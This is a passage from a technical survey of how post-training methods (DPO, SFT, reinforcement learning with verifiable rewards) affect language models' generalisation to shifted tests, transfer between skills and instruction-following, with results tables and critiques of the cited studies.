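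The separate reward model and DPO's implicit reward were evenly matched on familiar judgements, with the separate model more accurate in 52% of experiments. On unfamiliar judgements, the separate model was more accurate in more than 90% of experiments, and DPO's implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate in the worst case.

The unfamiliar sets differed from the training data in several ways at once, so the researchers also tested one change at a time. In one experiment they switched the prompts from Reddit posts to news articles. In another they kept the same prompts but used responses written by different models. The implicit reward did worse in both experiments.

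One suggested reason is that writing a good response is harder than recognising one. DPO has to learn preferences through the probabilities the model uses to write. The logarithm in the formula is a sum over tokens, so changing the probability of an incidental word moves the score just as changing that of an important word does. Incidental words may happen to go with good responses in training, and a new subject or writer can break that link. A separate reward model can also learn superficial patterns, but it doesn't have to score a response through the probability of every word.

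Separate reward models can generalise well. Kirk and colleagues trained one on Reddit summaries, and it agreed with human choices 75.8% of the time on Reddit and 71.6% on news. Agreement among people fell by a similar amount, from about 70% to about 66%.

The difference between the two rewards can affect the final language model. Lin, Seto and colleagues ran further rounds of DPO on a 2-billion-parameter model, using one reward or the other to label its new responses. After two rounds, its length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the separate reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

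A model trained with DPO may behave well on unfamiliar prompts even if its implicit reward judges other models' responses poorly. In the later results from Janiak and colleagues, although PPO had a separate reward model, DPO accepted fewer harmful requests than PPO on BeaverTails and slightly more on DataAdvisor. The 2024 finding is therefore a good reason to label new data with a separate reward model, but a weaker reason to expect a DPO model to generalise worse than a PPO one.

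### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

A sharper dispute concerns SFT and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. It began with *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then tested it under changed rules.

The first task is a card game in which the player must combine four card values, each used once, to make 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. If the cards are a king, a 2, a 4 and an ace, 10 × 2 + 4 × 1 makes 24 under the training rule. The same formula gives 30 under the test rule, where a correct answer is (13 − 1) × 4 ÷ 2.

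The second task is to follow directions through city streets. The model chose compass directions such as "north" in training, but had to choose relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. Both tasks had a text version and an image version. The researchers also made two purely visual changes, from black card suits to red ones and from New York to other cities.

Chu and colleagues started from one SFT checkpoint and continued training it with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation. In the reinforcement learning runs, a program checked the model's answers, flagged wrong ones and let the model try again.

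| Shifted test | Starting point | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, new values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, new values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, new directions, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, new directions, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card game, red suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

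(For navigation with new directions, the figures are the percentage of individual steps that were right.)

Reinforcement learning raised every score, while SFT lowered them all. The test was the same before and after training, so its difficulty can't explain the lower scores after SFT. The gains from reinforcement learning varied widely. With new card values, the model still failed about 85% of the time after reinforcement learning, and the improvement depended on repeated attempts. In a separate comparison on the text version, the improvement was 6.0 points with up to ten attempts and 0.5 points with one.

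Reinforcement learning needed supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first. Every run that started from the base model failed, because the output rambled and rarely contained an answer that the program could check. Runs also failed when they started from a checkpoint with too much SFT, which kept applying the old card values.

The 1.3% score for navigation in the table is much lower than the model would get by picking at random from the permitted directions. This suggests that it was still answering in compass directions, in which case the test barely measures its ability to find the way.

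### Models that stop reading the instructions

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models on Sokoban with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", then tested them with prompts that renamed the moves, for example as the numbers 1 to 4.

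The researchers first measured how often a response was valid, meaning that it used the new names or card values, whether or not the move was good. Validity started high and fell sharply as SFT went on, so the models followed changed instructions at first but stopped doing so during training.

They then built a "fake" version of the test, in which the prompt gave the new names but the marking program accepted only the old ones. On Sokoban with numbered moves, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on answers alone scored 0% on the real test and 93% on the fake one, so it was solving nearly all the puzzles while ignoring the instruction about names. This resembles the error reversion that Yang and colleagues found with altered programs, where models gave the familiar function's output.

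Lin, Sang and colleagues blame training prompts that never varied. If "up" always means up, the model can ignore the part of the prompt that defines the moves and lose nothing. They tried two changes to the SFT data. One was to vary the instructions, by giving the moves random names in each Sokoban example and changing the face-card values in the card game. The other was to include step-by-step reasoning before each answer. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent:

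| Test | SFT on answers | With varied prompts | With reasoning | With both | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, familiar | 98 | 91 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Sokoban, numbered moves | 0 | 89 | 80 | 98 | 69 |
| Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | 19 | 9 | 28 | 40 | 10 |
| Card game, familiar | 61 | 78 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| Card game, face cards worth 5 | 23 | 71 | 90 | 93 | 80 |
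| Card game, face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 | 6 | 7 | 86 | 89 | 80 |
| Card game, five cards | 0 | 1 | 26 | 29 | 22 |

Varied prompts almost completely fixed the problem with renamed moves. SFT on both kinds of improved data beat reinforcement learning in every row of the table. The main exception elsewhere was a Llama model that solved 37% of the five-card game's problems after reinforcement learning and 23% after the best SFT.

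The researchers' claim that varied prompts resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported holds for renamed moves, but not for the original card test, with values of 11, 12 and 13. On that test, varied prompts alone raised the score from 6% to 7%. The varied training data never gave a face card a value above 10, so the test also required arithmetic with numbers the model had not practised in the game. Adding reasoning as well raised the score substantially. The model therefore failed the original card test for at least two reasons: it disregarded the new rule, and it lacked working that could handle new numbers.

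The comparison with reinforcement learning favours SFT in several ways. The researchers trained a Qwen3-8B model on each task with reinforcement learning, then used only its correct solutions as the reasoning examples for SFT. The comparison includes no reinforcement learning run with varied prompts. On Sokoban, reinforcement learning brought the Llama model to only 43% even on familiar puzzles, which makes it a weak baseline. The researchers also chose the saved version of each model with the best average score on the tests themselves, so none of these tests was held out.

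### Coverage in the SFT data

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the amount and source of the training data. In a typical comparison, both methods use the same problems, but SFT trains on one solution to each, while reinforcement learning may generate eight. Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 12 general tasks, including science questions, planning and a Chinese exam.

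The researchers took SFT solutions from Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model, and from the copy of Qwen2.5-7B that they had already trained with reinforcement learning. They also varied the number of solutions. The smaller sets had one correct solution per problem, while the largest matched every attempt made during reinforcement learning, including about 98,000 with wrong answers.

| Training | Number of solutions | Average on general tasks |
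|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 33.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | – | 43.8 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT on the trained copy's solutions | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT on the trained copy's solutions | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT, 90% from the trained copy and 10% from Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

Reinforcement learning was clearly ahead of SFT with one solution per problem, but SFT on the trained copy's solutions caught up when it used the full number per problem. Repeating a smaller set of solutions for a similar amount of training gave worse results, so more computation alone does not explain why SFT caught up.

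The evidence from Hou and colleagues supports a tie between SFT with the best mixture and reinforcement learning, although they conclude that SFT generalises better. SFT leads by 0.6 points, and each average has a standard error of about 0.4, so the lead is about one standard error of the difference. These standard errors exclude variation between training runs, because the researchers ran each method only once. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and reinforcement learning scored 42.5.

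#### Rare methods

Their explanation is that a larger training set contains more ways of solving problems. They had a language model label the methods in each solution, such as a parity argument or a proof by contradiction, and found 138 methods, a few of them common and many rare. Larger training sets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used rare methods more often on the general tasks.

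In a further experiment, they replaced training solutions that used rare methods with other solutions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, correct responses that used a rare method fell from 108 to 40. This is good evidence that the data affects which methods a model uses, but weaker evidence that rare methods caused the gain in overall scores, because a model may solve the same problem with a common method.

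#### A theorem about rare methods

The paper also proves a result for a very simple model with one attention layer. Each question has $K$ possible clues, and each clue points to its own correct answer. Training prompts contain many clues, so any of the $K$ answers is acceptable. Each prompt in the shifted test contains only one kind of clue, and only the matching answer is correct.

Let $p_k$ be the share of the SFT examples for a question that give answer $k$. One answer is common and the rest are rare. After a single training step, and for large $K$:

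- Reinforcement learning answers the shifted prompts with an error of order $K^{-3}$, whichever clues they contain.
- SFT achieves the same if every answer in the test has $p_k \ge 1/\log K$.
- SFT is right at most half the time if every answer in the test has $p_k \le 1/K$.

This is because reinforcement learning rewards all correct answers equally, so it learns to detect every clue, whereas SFT copies the proportions in its data. With $K = 1{,}000$, the two thresholds are about 14.5% and 0.1%, and the theorem makes no claim about answers in between. The shares add up to 1, so at most six of the 1,000 answers could reach 14.5%. The result explains how SFT can lose rare methods, but its guarantee for SFT covers very few answers.

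The theorem also understates how hard reinforcement learning is. It uses the exact average reward over all answers, while a real run can reinforce only the answers it samples. The simple model also starts with every clue already linked to its answer, so training only has to direct the model's attention.

#### How much of the difference is format

Part of reinforcement learning's advantage may have little to do with reasoning. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. The base model scored 9.2%, but after SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem, it scored 1.1%. The most likely explanation for the lower score is that the marking program found no usable answer in most responses, perhaps because of their format or length.

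Reinforcement learning raised the MMLU-Pro score to 45.7%, while SFT on one solution per problem from the trained copy reached 19.4%. MMLU-Pro and its variant, MMLU-Pro+, account for about three-quarters of the 5-point difference between the two methods' averages across all 12 tasks. Giving a usable answer to an unfamiliar kind of question is part of generalising, but it is different from transferring mathematical reasoning to science or planning.

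### What remains in dispute

The two replies show that SFT does not always make a model memorise. With varied instructions, written-out reasoning and enough solutions, SFT matched reinforcement learning on several shifted tests. But in both studies, the best SFT data came largely from models already trained with reinforcement learning. When Hou and colleagues used only Qwen3-14B's solutions, SFT on Qwen2.5-7B stayed about 7 points behind, even with 138,000 solutions. SFT may therefore be a good way to copy what reinforcement learning has found, but not to discover it.

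This does not explain why the trained copy's solutions worked better than those of a stronger model. They may have been closer to what the base model would already write, so learning from them disturbed its other abilities less. Lin, Sang and colleagues sought a similar benefit by penalising changes to the model during SFT. The penalty helped with changed instructions, though less than varied prompts did, and sometimes worsened performance on harder puzzles.

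*What Should SFT Learn?* (Gu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the SFT objective instead of the data. The method compares the probability the base model gives each token of a solution with and without the problem visible. If seeing the problem raises the probability from 10% to 50%, that removes about 70% of the token's surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability). Training gives more weight to such tokens and little to those that are already predictable from the earlier text. Gu and colleagues report better results than ordinary SFT in mathematics and coding, especially on harder tests. Those benchmarks don't change the rules as the card game does, so it is unclear whether the method would stop a model from ignoring new instructions.

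Neither reply to Chu and colleagues used images, so nobody has yet shown that better data would prevent the losses they found with red-suited cards and new cities. The claim that "RL generalizes" is also too broad, since reinforcement learning lowered the score on unfamiliar matrix problems by 30 points in OMEGA. None of these researchers trained a model with more than 11 billion parameters. A fairer test would give SFT and reinforcement learning the same varied prompts, use SFT solutions written by people or by a model that had no reinforcement learning on the task, and repeat each run with several random seeds.

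## Whether training in one skill carries over to the others

Most of the shifted tests described so far stay within one skill, for example by changing the rules of a card game or the constraints on an explanation. Developers also need to know how training in one skill affects the others. Training on price problems like the one about pens might help a model write the Python function, have no effect on its coding, or make it worse at explaining why the sky is blue in fewer than 50 words.

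### How to read a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix is a table that shows how training in each of several skills affects performance in all of them. Researchers train a separate copy of a model on each skill, test every copy on all the skills, and subtract the original model's scores. Each row is a skill trained and each column is a skill tested. A negative entry means that training in the row's skill lowered the score in the column's skill.

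We can build a table with real scores from *To Mix or To Merge* (2026). The study trained Qwen3-4B-Base with SFT on 14 million examples of mathematics, science, code and chat, then trained separate copies of that model with RLVR, each on one domain. The table averages two benchmarks per skill: AIME 2024 and 2025 for mathematical reasoning, two versions of LiveCodeBench for coding, and IFEval and IFBench for instruction-following.

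| RLVR on | Mathematical reasoning | Coding | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (score after SFT) | 53.7 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Mathematics | +20.4 | +3.1 | +1.4 |
| Coding | +4.7 | +8.0 | +0.1 |
| Instruction-following | +10.5 | +3.0 | +16.3 |

The size of the gains depends heavily on which model they are measured from. Before SFT, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 7.7 on the two AIME tests. With that model as the baseline, every entry in the mathematics column would exceed 50 points, and most of each gain would come from SFT.

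Entries within a column are safer to compare than entries along a row, because they come from the same test. Coding training raised the coding score by 8.0 points, and mathematics training raised it by 3.1, about 40% as much. The diagonal entry, where the model is trained and tested on the same skill, is also a control for difficulty because it shows whether direct practice could raise the score at all.

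In this matrix, instruction-following training raised the mathematics score half as much as mathematics training did, but mathematics training barely affected instruction-following. The 1.4-point gain in instruction-following partly reflects a 1.7-point rise on IFBench, or about five prompts. Learning to obey word limits may not be what improved mathematics, since random rewards can also raise some models' mathematics scores. A row for random rewards would help to show how much of the 10.5-point gain in mathematics depends on the constraints. The matrix also has no column for conduct, which training on a narrow task can change.

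### What mathematics training does to other skills

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, asked whether rapid progress on mathematics benchmarks had made models better at anything else. They sorted 12 benchmarks into three groups: mathematics, other reasoning (coding, science, planning and medical exams), and "non-reasoning" tasks (IFEval, questions about a passage, common sense about time, and recognising invented facts). For a group $g$ containing $n_g$ benchmarks, with scores $R_b$, the average relative gain is

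$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{b \in g} \frac{R_b^{\text{after}} - R_b^{\text{before}}}{R_b^{\text{before}}}$$

The transferability index divides this by the relative gain in mathematics:

$$\text{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

An index of 50 means the group's scores rose half as much as the mathematics scores, relative to where each started. If mathematics improved, a negative index means the other scores fell.

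Huan and colleagues calculated the index for a range of released models. All nine SFT models they list had a negative index for non-reasoning tasks, from −3 to −166, while five of the six models trained with reinforcement learning had a positive one. They concluded that the training method predicts transfer more consistently than a model's size or family.

However, the two groups of models had different starting points. Seven of the nine SFT models started from models that already followed instructions, and so had more to lose, while all six reinforcement learning models started from base models. One pair in the survey avoids this problem, because both versions of General-Reasoner started from Qwen3-14B-Base. The SFT version had an index of −57 and the reinforcement learning version +39.

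#### A controlled comparison and a re-run

The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B-Base themselves on 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by SFT to imitate long, correct solutions from Qwen3-32B, and another earned rewards for correct answers. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, later repeated the comparison with the same model and source of problems. These are some of the scores from both studies:

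| Test | 2025: before | SFT | RL | 2026: before | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| Instruction-following (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 |
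| Invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 29.1 |

In both studies, SFT on mathematics lowered the coding score and greatly lowered the instruction-following score. Reinforcement learning left the IFEval score almost unchanged in the 2025 study but lowered it by 6.6 points in the 2026 study. The re-run used 200 training steps instead of 140, which may explain part of the difference.

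The index divides each gain by the starting score, so a low starting score can inflate the result. On the planning test, the same base model scored 10.7 in one study and 54.3 in the other, most likely because the prompts or marking differed. The rise from 10.7 to 65.4 counts as a gain of 511%, which makes up 87% of the total gain in other reasoning. Recalculating the index from the published scores gives 84 for reinforcement learning and 86 for SFT, although the paper prints 79.6 and 68.6. Without the planning test, the figures would be 15 and −1. Reinforcement learning still transfers better, but much less of the mathematics gain carries over than the published index suggests.

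Some of the SFT scores are too low to reflect lost ability alone. HaluEval asks models to tell true statements from made-up ones, so guessing would score far above the SFT model's 2.3%. In the re-run, the SFT model also scored zero on a set of science questions, where the base model had scored 42.2. Its output on that test was limited to 4,096 tokens, and a model that has learned to reason at length can easily use those up before it answers.

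Huan and colleagues found direct evidence that the style of the training solutions had spread. They asked each trained model for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets, then compared the tokens it wrote with the base model's token rankings. The ranking had shifted for 14 tokens in the reinforcement learning model's response and for 158 in the SFT model's. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", which are common in long mathematical reasoning. Pages of deliberation would annoy a user who wanted an email, but they do not mean that the model has lost the ability to write one.

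The damage from SFT also depends on how developers carry it out. In the earlier experiments by Hou and colleagues, SFT on mathematics did as well on general tasks as reinforcement learning when it used enough solutions from a suitable source. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) replicated an earlier finding of weak transfer from mathematics SFT using the same short training, but longer training gave a different result.

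#### Why the same training can help one model and hurt another

Cheng, Huang and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, which Google had already post-trained, on the same mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised Gemma's score on a test of software tool use from 43.3 to 52.6, but lowered Qwen's from 30.9 to 22.7.

Their explanation treats each response as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. For a new prompt, let $\pi_0$ be the base model's probabilities, $S$ the strategies that the training problems most favour, and $M$ the strategies that work on this prompt. If training runs to its limit with almost no penalty for moving away from the base model, then

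$$\Pr(\text{workable strategy after training}) = \frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

Suppose a base model tries exhaustive search on a coding problem 50% of the time, a formula 30% of the time and binary search 20% of the time. Both searches work and the formula doesn't, so the model picks a workable strategy 70% of the time. If mathematics training leaves the model using only formulas and binary search, in the same ratio as before, that figure falls to 0.2/0.5, or 40%. If training leaves only the two searches, the figure rises to 100%. Losing a workable strategy in this way would explain why training lowered a model's score on unfamiliar matrix problems in OMEGA.

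Like the earlier theorem about rare methods, the theory predicts that SFT is riskier, because it reinforces only the strategies in the example solutions.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues found some support for this account by sampling 16 responses to each of 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts, though these strategies may have been rare in the base model rather than new. The formula also leaves out any improvement in how well the model carries out a strategy.

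### Which domains gain from training elsewhere

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built a larger matrix. Their dataset, Guru, has 92,000 problems in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting a program's output or input) and questions about tables. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time.

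Performance in mathematics, code and science improved substantially with training in other domains. Performance in logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the training included problems of the same kind. The researchers suggest that the base models had already seen a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out those skills. They did not measure this exposure because they did not have the base models' training data.

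Test difficulty is a competing explanation. Within mathematics and code, training in other domains raised scores on easier tests, such as MATH-500 and HumanEval, much more than on the harder AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench. Scores rose least on the tests where they started lowest.

Answer format may also contribute. Guru-32B, whose training included zebra puzzles, scored 45.2 on them. Two models that other teams had trained on mathematics, from the same 32-billion-parameter base, scored 0.5 and 1.2. The test gives partial credit, so even a randomly completed grid should usually earn more than 1%. The marking program probably could not read most of the mathematics models' answers. Cheng, Hao and colleagues reduced this problem in the matrix itself by using one system prompt throughout and training until scores levelled off.

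*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) provides better evidence about the effect of exposure because it varied the base model's training data. Reinforcement learning carried reasoning over to a new context only if that data included some examples of the context, but about 1% was enough.

The difficulty of the training problems also affects transfer. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues replaced mathematics problems spanning the full range of difficulty with mostly hard ones, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score rose from 15.8 to 21.7. Its score on HumanEval, an easy coding test, fell from 82.3 to 73.1, a loss that a developer would have missed by checking only the mathematics scores.

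*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that mathematics training helped every other domain, but mathematics was the hardest to improve by training on other domains. Writing SQL queries was the most isolated skill. By contrast, *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on chat prompts, with a reward model, improved mathematics and code nearly as much as RLVR on mathematics did. Gains on open-ended requests required a reward model and grew as the training prompts became more open-ended.

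These disagreements make it unwise to apply one model's transfer matrix to another. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) instead estimates transfer during training and uses the estimates to choose which domain to train on next. On models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy across 14 benchmarks by 1.6 to 2.8 points over simpler schedules.

### Training on several skills at once

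Developers of general assistants can mix all the domains in one training run, or they can train specialists and combine them, as Kimi K3's developers did. *To Mix or To Merge* compared the two approaches on five domains. The mixed model scored 73.4 on AIME 2025 and 61.2 on IFBench, slightly above the specialists' 70.4 and 59.5. On the newer version of LiveCodeBench, it scored 56.6, slightly below the coding specialist's 58.9. Distilling the specialists into one model gave similar results, but the mixed run needed 58% as much GPU time.

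Guru's mixed run also matched or beat its single-domain runs. That comparison is less even, because the mixed run used 18,000 problems and each single-domain run used 3,000.

Several other studies found more interference. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) trained models on mathematics and chat, either in turn or together. Models trained either way fell short of the best specialists. Changing the mixture from one part mathematics and nine parts chat to the reverse did not solve the problem. In *One Step, One Lead* (2026), joint training left Qwen3-4B clearly behind the specialists in mathematics, chat and instruction-following, and slightly behind in code.

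Both of these studies included chat, which *To Mix or To Merge* used in SFT but not in reinforcement learning. Training on chat may reward a different style of response from training on competition mathematics, just as training on constraints alone made Tülu 3 worse at ordinary requests. The studies also used different data and training settings, so the difference in style is only a possible explanation.

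The order of training can also matter. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that models did better when trained on mathematics before science than the other way round. Training on science, then mathematics, then logic severely damaged performance in all three.

### Reasoning training and obedience to instructions

A model can solve a problem correctly while ignoring instructions about how to write the answer. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a benchmark that tests for this with 420 prompts, each combining a mathematics problem with one to three verifiable constraints. A similar prompt might pose the pen problem and ask for a response entirely in lowercase, with no commas.

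Fu and colleagues tested 23 reasoning models. The best, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints on 50.7% of prompts, and nine models scored below 20%. They concluded that there is a trade-off between reasoning and following instructions, based partly on the finding that models seldom solved a problem and met its constraints in the same response.

That pattern would also appear if the two skills were unrelated. Qwen3-0.6B solved 32.1% of the problems and met all the constraints on 27.9%. If the two outcomes were independent, it would do both on 9% of prompts, solve only the problem on 23% and meet only the constraints on 19%.

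Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics in several ways:

| Training | All constraints met | Average on mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| SFT on long solutions | 7.9 | 23.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 32.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5 | 28.4 |
| The same, with a small reward for format | 14.5 | 24.8 |

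SFT halved the number of prompts on which the model met every constraint, from 67 to 33, a far larger drop than chance would explain. The other three models met every constraint on only about 10% of prompts before SFT, and each lost at most nine prompts. These changes are too small to be convincing individually, but nearly all were in the same direction.

#### Long reasoning and remedies

Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning puts too much text between the user's constraint and the final answer. To test this, they kept a small model reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop. The model met a smaller share of constraints the more often they did this.

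They then limited the length of responses during reinforcement learning. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the same model met all the constraints on 19.0% of prompts and averaged 28.7 on mathematics. With a limit of about 8,000, it met them on 14.3% and averaged 39.8. The difference in meeting constraints amounts to 20 prompts and could be due to chance.

Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning worked better. For Qwen3-32B, this raised the share of prompts with every constraint met from 43.8% to 59.3%, so the model could evidently have followed many of the constraints it had missed. It also lowered the share of correct answers from 70.0% to 63.8%.

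Later results suggest that developers can avoid much of the conflict by training both skills. In *To Mix or To Merge*, mathematics training alone did not lower either instruction-following score, and the mixed run raised the AIME 2025 score by 22 points and the IFBench score by 23. Both runs started from a model with extensive general SFT, unlike the Qwen2.5 models in the MathIF experiment. Olmo 3 also became much better at following new constraints during training that included mathematics and code.

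Those tests check only the final answer. *ReasonIF* (2025) gave open models, including GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, instructions about the reasoning itself, such as its language, format or length. Even the best model complied in fewer than 25% of cases, and compliance fell as problems got harder. The paper also explored two remedies, reasoning over several turns and fine-tuning on synthetic examples.

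### The same procedure as code, a graph or ordinary language

Moving from mathematics to coding changes both the skill and the form of the prompt. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) changed only the form. In their main task, a model must find the shortest time needed to complete a set of steps, some of which can happen at once.

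One problem is to find the shortest time needed to make a salad. Preparing the salad takes 30 minutes and the dressing takes 10, and both must be done before a final 5-minute step. The salad and dressing can be prepared at the same time, so the answer is 35 minutes, the length of the longest chain of steps. In the graph version, the model is given the durations and a list of which numbered step leads to which, and must find the longest path. In the code version, it is given a Python function that finds the longest path, along with the inputs, and must work out the output.

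The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Olmo models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on problems in one form at a time, using GRPO and three kinds of SFT. Each form had 1,364 training problems and 225 test problems. Models often did well on the form they were trained on, but training on graphs or code did not reliably help with ordinary language. GRPO gave the best results on the trained form, but much of its advantage disappeared on the others.

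In one failure, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on graphs had to plan a fishing trip in which buying a rod and buying bait could happen at the same time. It added up the time for every step and got 85 minutes, but the correct answer is 80.

#### A benefit that appears only after more training

Graph training nevertheless left the same model better prepared to learn the task in ordinary language. Each of these GRPO runs had 80 steps:

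| Training | Accuracy in ordinary language |
|---|---|
| Ordinary language only | 69.8% |
| Graphs, then ordinary language | 78.2% |
| Ordinary language, then graphs | 43.1% |

The second model matched GPT-4o, which had no training on the task. A transfer matrix would not show this benefit because it records scores immediately after the first stage of training. The low score in the last row also suggests that later training on one form can damage what a model learned from another.

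The benefit depended on the form and the model. Starting with code instead of graphs gave 38.2%, worse than the 53.8% from half as much training on language alone. With Olmo-2-7B, starting with graphs raised the score from 61.3% to 63.1%, which was not statistically significant. But the same model improved from 43.1% to 56.9% on a version of the test in African American Vernacular English, which neither stage of training had included.

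### Larger models

Cheng, Hao and colleagues found very similar patterns of transfer at 7 and 32 billion parameters. This is the clearest evidence here that the differences between domains are not limited to small models. In Huan and colleagues' survey, larger models lost less on non-reasoning tasks. The index for one SFT recipe, S1.1, was −166 at 7 billion parameters and −37 at 32 billion.

Larger models do not always follow instructions better. On MathIF, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions met all the constraints on 41.4% of prompts, slightly fewer than Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters.

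It is less clear whether larger models also fail to transfer between code, graphs and language. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues did not train larger models, because those already did reasonably well on the planning task.

Results from large commercial models suggest that a model can reason well and still follow instructions. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) counted 660 instruction violations by GPT-5, 812 by o4-mini and 1,061 by DeepSeek-R1. But the paper compares finished models from different generations and developers, not one model before and after reasoning training, so it cannot show whether that training made any of them worse at following instructions.

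## What score tables from many models reveal

Training several copies of a model in different ways is expensive, and outsiders can't do it with closed models. Comparing the scores of many finished models on the same tests is much cheaper. These scores can show whether one model does unusually well on unfamiliar prompts, or whether two skills tend to improve together. But finished models differ in size, base model and training data all at once, so any pattern in the scores could have several causes.

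### Scores that lie near a line

An image classifier's accuracy on a familiar test often predicts its accuracy on a shifted one. When many models are plotted on a graph with one score on each axis, the points lie close to a line. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports this pattern for several natural shifts and a wide range of models. It also gives examples of shifts without such a line, including images altered to fool a classifier.

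Where a line exists, effective robustness is a model's distance above it:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\text{acc}_{\text{in}}$ and $\text{acc}_{\text{out}}$ are model $f$'s accuracies on the familiar and shifted tests, and $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) found that the line fits best after converting each accuracy $a$ to its logit, $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

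Suppose that, across many models, the logit of the unfamiliar score is the logit of the familiar score minus 1. Three invented models compare as follows:

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Gap | Predicted unfamiliar | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 84 | 11 | 87.5 | −3.5 |
| Model B | 80 | 66 | 14 | 59.5 | +6.5 |
| Model C | 50 | 35 | 15 | 26.9 | +8.1 |

Model A has the smallest gap, but models with similar scores on the familiar test usually have an even smaller gap. Model C is the furthest above the line but solves the fewest unfamiliar problems. Effective robustness can help identify training methods worth studying, but it is a poor way to choose a model to use.

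#### Language models after post-training

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) applied the same measure to language models that answer questions about a passage. It fitted the line to models fully fine-tuned for that task, so they all shared a familiar test. Today's assistants share no such test because each developer trains on a different mixture of data.

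This can make a model look robust when it isn't. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) proposes predicting the shifted score from several familiar tests instead of one. By this measure, CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures, lost the advantage it had shown in earlier comparisons.

The instruction-following scores reported earlier suggest that a single line would fit post-trained models badly. Olmo 3 Instruct 3.1, Olmo 3 Think 3.0 and the reasoning model trained from the Llama 3.1 8B base all scored 88 or 89 on IFEval, but 39.7, 47.6 and 54.1 respectively on IFBench. With 300 prompts, each IFBench score has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the spread.

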